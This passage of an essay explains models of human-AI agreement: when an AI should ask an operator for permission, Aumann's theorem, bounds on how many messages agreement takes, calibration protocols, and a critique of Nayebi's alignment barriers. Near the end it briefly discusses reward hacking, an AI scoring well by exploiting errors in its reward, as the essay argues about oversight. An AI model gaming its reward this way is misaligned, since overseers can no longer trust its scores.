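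In Tong's example, an AI controls a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors have detected a damaged bracket, which the human operator can't see. The attempt is worth −840 points to her on average if the bracket is damaged and 430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects the attempt to be worth 49 (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840). A question from the AI loses the pair 100 points, and she can stop the robot only if the AI asks.

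If the human ignores what a question reveals, she will let the robot continue even when the AI asks. The AI therefore has no reason to ask, and the robot will probably bring down the stack. But if both players know that the AI asks only when it has found damage, she will stop the robot when the AI asks.

The AI doesn't know her priorities either. It thinks she is equally likely to want to stop the robot or to accept the damage. Asking still gains 320 points on average when the bracket is damaged (0.5 × 840 − 100). If she infers from the question that the bracket is damaged, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that she would want to stop the robot is above about 12%, however rare damage is. If she doesn't make that inference, she will intervene only if she already thought damage was more than 34% likely.

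Real operators may not ignore questions so completely. In the alert experiment described earlier, people inferred information that an assistance system didn't give them. But an operator who doesn't know in which situations the AI asks questions can't tell how strongly to react to one.

If the task repeats with the same bracket, she can also learn from accidents. The robot topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time with a damaged bracket, and never with an undamaged one. She would probably learn about the damage after one attempt, but only through a serious accident. The AI could instead ask even though she will ignore the question this time, so that she is ready to stop the robot next time. If she updates her beliefs only between rounds and the discount factor is 0.9, Tong's formula implies that asking is better than never asking when the chance that she would want to stop the robot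 is above about 13%. Tong doesn't compare asking with waiting for an accident, and the best policy over many rounds is still unknown.

Tong suggests designing the AI so that its questions are credible, for example by having it ask rarely. If the AI asked before every lift, the operator would learn nothing about the bracket from its questions. She would go back to her 30% estimate and let the robot continue.

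## Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

When the warehouse AI asks for permission, the operator learns that it has found a problem, but not how serious the problem is. The AI could tell her more by stating the probability of an accident. She could reply with her own estimate, the AI could revise its number in response, and so on. Models of this exchange usually assume that both players report their estimates honestly. They deal with whether the estimates converge, how long this takes, and how accurate the result is.

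In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that rational players can't "agree to disagree". If two players have a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Neither player needs to know what evidence the other has.

To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that the person's estimate is 1/3 and the AI's is 1/2. Take all the situations compatible with what is common knowledge. Whatever the person might have observed in these situations, her estimate would be 1/3, so the event's average probability across all of them is 1/3. By the same reasoning about the AI, the average is 1/2, which is a contradiction.

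The theorem doesn't cover how the estimates become common knowledge. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described a process in which the players take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what the other's announcement implies. If the number of possible situations is finite, the players reach the same estimate after a finite number of announcements.

### An exchange in four statements

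Suppose one of a machine's nine numbered components has failed, and each is equally likely to be at fault. The person's gauge shows whether the fault is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The AI's sensor shows whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each player knows how the other's instrument works but can't see its reading. Components 3 and 4 share a circuit board, and the players want to estimate the probability that the fault is on that board. In fact, component 1 has failed.

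| Speaker | Estimate | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/3 | The fault is not in 7–9, or she would have said 0 |
| AI | 1/2 | The fault is not in 5 or 6, or the AI would have said 0 |
| Person | 1/3 | The fault is not in 4, or she would have said 1 |
| AI | 1/3 | Nothing new |

The person gives an estimate of 1/3 twice, but only her second statement changes the AI's estimate. If component 4 had failed, her gauge would have shown 4–6, and the AI's estimate of 1/2 would have let her rule out 5 and 6. She would then have been certain that the fault was on the board. Because she repeats 1/3 instead, the AI can rule out component 4.

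This inference is sound only if she took the AI's statement into account. Suppose component 4 has failed, but she ignores the AI's statement and repeats 1/3 out of habit. The AI wrongly rules out component 4 and lowers its own estimate to 1/3. They now agree on 1/3, although their two readings together prove that the fault is on the board. An AI that allowed for a 50% chance that she wasn't updating would lower its estimate only to 43%. As with the person who walks on the pavement, the AI has to judge how she chose her statement before interpreting it.

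### Agreement without shared knowledge

Two players who reason perfectly can still agree without pooling what they know. Suppose the person sees one fair coin and the AI sees another, and they estimate the probability that the coins match. Whatever the person sees, the AI's coin is equally likely to match hers or not, so she says 1/2. The AI says 1/2 for the same reason. Since each would have said this whatever its coin showed, neither learns anything about the other's coin. They agree immediately and would stay at 1/2 however many times they exchanged estimates, but if each told the other which side its coin showed, both would know whether the coins match.

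In the machine example, by contrast, the agreed estimate of 1/3 is also the right estimate given both readings. Aumann's theorem guarantees only that the players' estimates will be equal.

### How many messages agreement takes

The process of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis would be of little use if it took millions of announcements. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), expected to find that long conversations explain why honest people still disagree. He proved something close to the opposite. To bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, two players with a common prior need at most

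1/(δε²)

messages. For estimates that are within 0.25 of each other with a probability of 75%, this is 64 messages. For estimates within 0.1 with a probability of 90%, it is 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on how much the players know, so two experts with a lifetime of evidence need no more messages than two people with a gauge each.

The proof tracks the average squared estimate across all possible situations. In the machine example, this average is 2/27 for the person's first estimate, 3/27 for the AI's reply, and 4/27 for each of the last two. Each time a listener forms a new estimate, the average rises by the mean squared difference between that estimate and the speaker's. If the two differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average rises by more than δε². Since it can't exceed 1, such a disagreement can't happen more than 1/(δε²) times.

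In another version, each player says only whether its estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as the estimate of an outsider who had heard the conversation. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²). But the constant in Aaronson's proof, which he didn't try to make small, is 3,072, so the guaranteed maximum for the 64-message example rises to almost 200,000 messages.

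The bound also relies on the common prior being accurate. The 75% in the example is a probability according to that prior, so if the true situation is one that both players considered almost impossible, they may never get close to agreement.

Aaronson also shows how much such conversations differ from ordinary arguments. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. She should then expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. His evidence may move him to 85% or 95%, but she should expect the differences in each direction to average out. Few people enter an argument expecting the other side to adopt their view entirely, or expecting to move as far themselves.

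The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. Aaronson gives a method by which players with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians, but acknowledges that it is not practical. Its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that is already about 262,000 when ε and δ are both 0.25.

### Replacing rationality with a track record

A doctor who works with a diagnostic AI doesn't share a prior with it and can't carry out Bayesian updates over every possible patient, but both can have a track record. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses these track records to obtain similar guarantees without assuming that either player is Bayesian.

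A new patient arrives each day. The AI has the patient's records, and the doctor can examine the patient. They take turns stating the probability that the patient has a disease until their estimates are within ε of each other, and then they find out whether the patient has it.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance turn out to have the disease. Collina and colleagues require conversation calibration, which also takes account of what the other player has just said. Take all the patients for whom the AI said 70% in the third round after the doctor had said 50% in the second. Of these patients, 70% should have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every other round, and the doctor must meet the corresponding condition. In symbols, the AI's condition for a round k in which it speaks is

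Σ 1[AI says v in round k] · 1[doctor said v′ in round k − 1] · (v − y) = 0

for every v and v′. The sum runs over the days on which the conversation reached round k, y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and 1[·] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

If both players meet the condition, then over enough days they agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound, for a similar reason. When the AI replaces the doctor's 50% with a calibrated 70%, the average squared error for those patients falls by 0.2², or 0.04. In the same way, every further round with a disagreement larger than ε reduces the average squared error by at least ε² on the days when it occurs. The error can't fall below zero, which limits the number of such rounds. Because each of these rounds reduces the error, longer conversations also improve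 more on both players' first estimates.

The condition is weaker than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets it whatever the other player does. It is also easier to enforce, because the AI needs to be right on average only for each pair of latest statements, not for each possible conversation. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated with any partner.

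No algorithm can do this for the doctor, and although the condition requires little computation, it is hard for a person to meet. If both players round to the nearest 10%, there are 121 possible pairs of statements in each round. With 50 patients for each pair, she would need about 6,000 patients to check her calibration in a single round.

If the AI meets its half of the condition, each of its statements is at least as accurate, on average, as the human's statement just before it, even if she doesn't meet her half. But without her half, the pair is not guaranteed to converge, because her next statement could undo the improvement.

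Doctors may find it easier to name a treatment than a probability, so Collina and colleagues also let the players exchange recommended actions. The players stop when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 instead of 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, whereas exchanging a probability for each of d outcomes would multiply the limit for a single probability by d.

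### When the agreed estimate is as good as a pooled one

The guarantee of greater accuracy is relative to the players' own first estimates, not to what they could conclude from all their information. In the coin game, two players who always say 1/2 are perfectly conversation-calibrated, but they agree at once and gain nothing from the exchange.

Agreement implies accuracy under a condition that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls rectangle substitutes. Roughly, each player's information must improve the estimate less when the other's information is already available, and this must hold no matter what the conversation has revealed.

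The tiger game meets this condition. With no growl, the best estimate for each door is 50%, and its average squared error is 0.25. One growl reduces the error by 0.12, to 0.13, and a second reduces it by only another 0.04. If the person and the AI both hear a growl on the left, she says 85%, the AI says 97%, and she then says 97% too. That is the right estimate given both growls. In the coin game, however, seeing one coin does not reduce the error, and seeing the second reduces it by the full 0.25.

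The general guarantee requires very close agreement. In the result from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, the players run Aaronson's short-message protocol with a tolerance of one-billionth to ensure that their estimates are within a mean squared distance of ε = 0.01 of the pooled estimate. The number of bits grows as 1/ε³, which is one million for this ε, before any constant factor. Another protocol needs a number of bits proportional only to log(1/ε) under the same condition.

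A doctor and an AI will often have information that works more like the coins. The doctor may know which drugs a patient takes at home, while the AI knows which drugs are dangerous together. Neither fact is alarming without the other, so the doctor and the AI might both put the risk at 1% and stop talking. An interface that shows only probabilities would hide the problem. The players need to exchange the facts themselves, at least when one player's information could change what the other's means.

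Agreeing on actions can waste information in the same way. Suppose the players in the coin game can bet on a match, bet on a mismatch, or decline to bet. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one pays 0, and declining pays 0.6. Each player expects 0.5 from either bet, so both recommend declining. By exchanging two bits, they could have identified the correct bet and earned 1.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses such losses for players who take turns naming the action they expect to be best. Even in games that need little communication, reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits. The value of the agreement also decays exponentially with the amount of communication the game needs. These results are compatible with the guarantee of Collina and colleagues, which counts rounds instead of bits, allows some failures, and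 compares the outcome only with what each player would have done at first.

### Many objectives and many people

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the analysis from a single question for two players, such as a diagnosis, to M objectives, such as helpfulness and privacy, and N players, some human and some AI. For each objective, a function assigns every possible situation a score from 0 to 1, and each player estimates the expected score. The players agree when, for every objective, any two players' estimates are within ε of each other with high probability. Nayebi counts how many bits they must exchange to reach agreement.

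The players need not have a common prior. The distance between their priors is ν, and D is the number of possible situations for each objective. The table gives Nayebi's lower bounds, leaving out constant factors.

| Ways of communicating that the bound covers | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the players' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | MN² [ν + log(1/ε)] |
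| Those that first construct a common prior by a particular method, with a limit on how much each bit can reveal | MN² [Dν + log(1/ε)] |

He also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. With one objective (M = 1), two players (N = 2), and ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term alone is about 1.3 million.

Nayebi infers that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, so people must agree on a small set of objectives or decide which ones come first. The bounds apply even to perfectly rational players with unlimited computing power, and he argues that the problem can only be harder for real people and AIs.

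### Does the inference hold?

For one person and one AI, the general bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives. With 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, it is about 27,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. If the person had to supply half of these bits through yes-or-no answers that took five seconds each, she would need about 18 hours, which is burdensome but not intractable. Nayebi points out that the total grows exponentially if the number of objectives does, but in that case most of the difficulty comes from assuming so many separate objectives.

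The bound is also a worst case. Some collections of objectives require this much communication, but human values may require less. If 1,000 objectives all depended on the same ten facts about a person, the players could exchange those ten facts and work out the rest.

The factor N² is doubtful when everyone can hear every message. The proof in the first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) adds up the bits that each pair of players needs, but one announcement can serve many pairs. Suppose each of 1,000 players knows one number between 0 and 1, and they want to estimate the average. If each announces its number to the nearest hundredth, everyone can calculate the average to that accuracy. This takes about 7,000 bits, whereas adding up the bits for each pair gives millions. The larger figure makes sense only if a message to 999 listeners counts 999 times.

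The bound that includes D is a much more serious problem. A situation with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible states, so if ν is 0.5, two players would need on the order of two billion bits for each objective. But this bound applies to players who first construct a common prior, and the calibration approach shows that players can sometimes do without one. The number of rounds in the protocol of Collina and colleagues doesn't depend on D.

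That approach has its own limitation, which gives Nayebi's conclusion some support. The doctor and the AI can become calibrated because they eventually find out who was ill, but nobody gets a comparable answer about whether a decision struck the right balance between privacy and safety. Without such answers, the players can't build a track record, and they may be left with the demanding task of reconciling their priors.

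Comments on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a summary of Nayebi's work, raise the further objection that an AI may already have most of the necessary bits from its training data. One reply is that the bound still applies, because the AI has to receive the bits at some point. But another commenter notes that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits. By the two-player formula, with ε = 0.01, that would be enough for tens of trillions of objectives. The comparison is generous, because much of the text is irrelevant to anyone's values, but it still shows that the total number of bits matters less than the number that people must spend time and attention providing.

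Nayebi also argues that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by exploiting errors in its reward, is inevitable when there are many possible situations and only limited samples. His reason is that the samples will miss rare situations in which the reward is badly wrong. Even 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million cases. His advice to concentrate oversight on the most dangerous situations follows from this sampling problem, whether or not an AI would always find and exploit the errors.

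The most serious problem is that people can agree on estimates and still disagree on values. In Nayebi's model, all players use the same scoring function for each objective and disagree only about which situation they are in. The situation can include facts about what each person wants, so the players can learn about one another's preferences. But two people may know everything about a planned motorway, including how much each resident wants it, and still disagree about whether to build it. Exchanging estimates won't help them agree, because they already have the same information.
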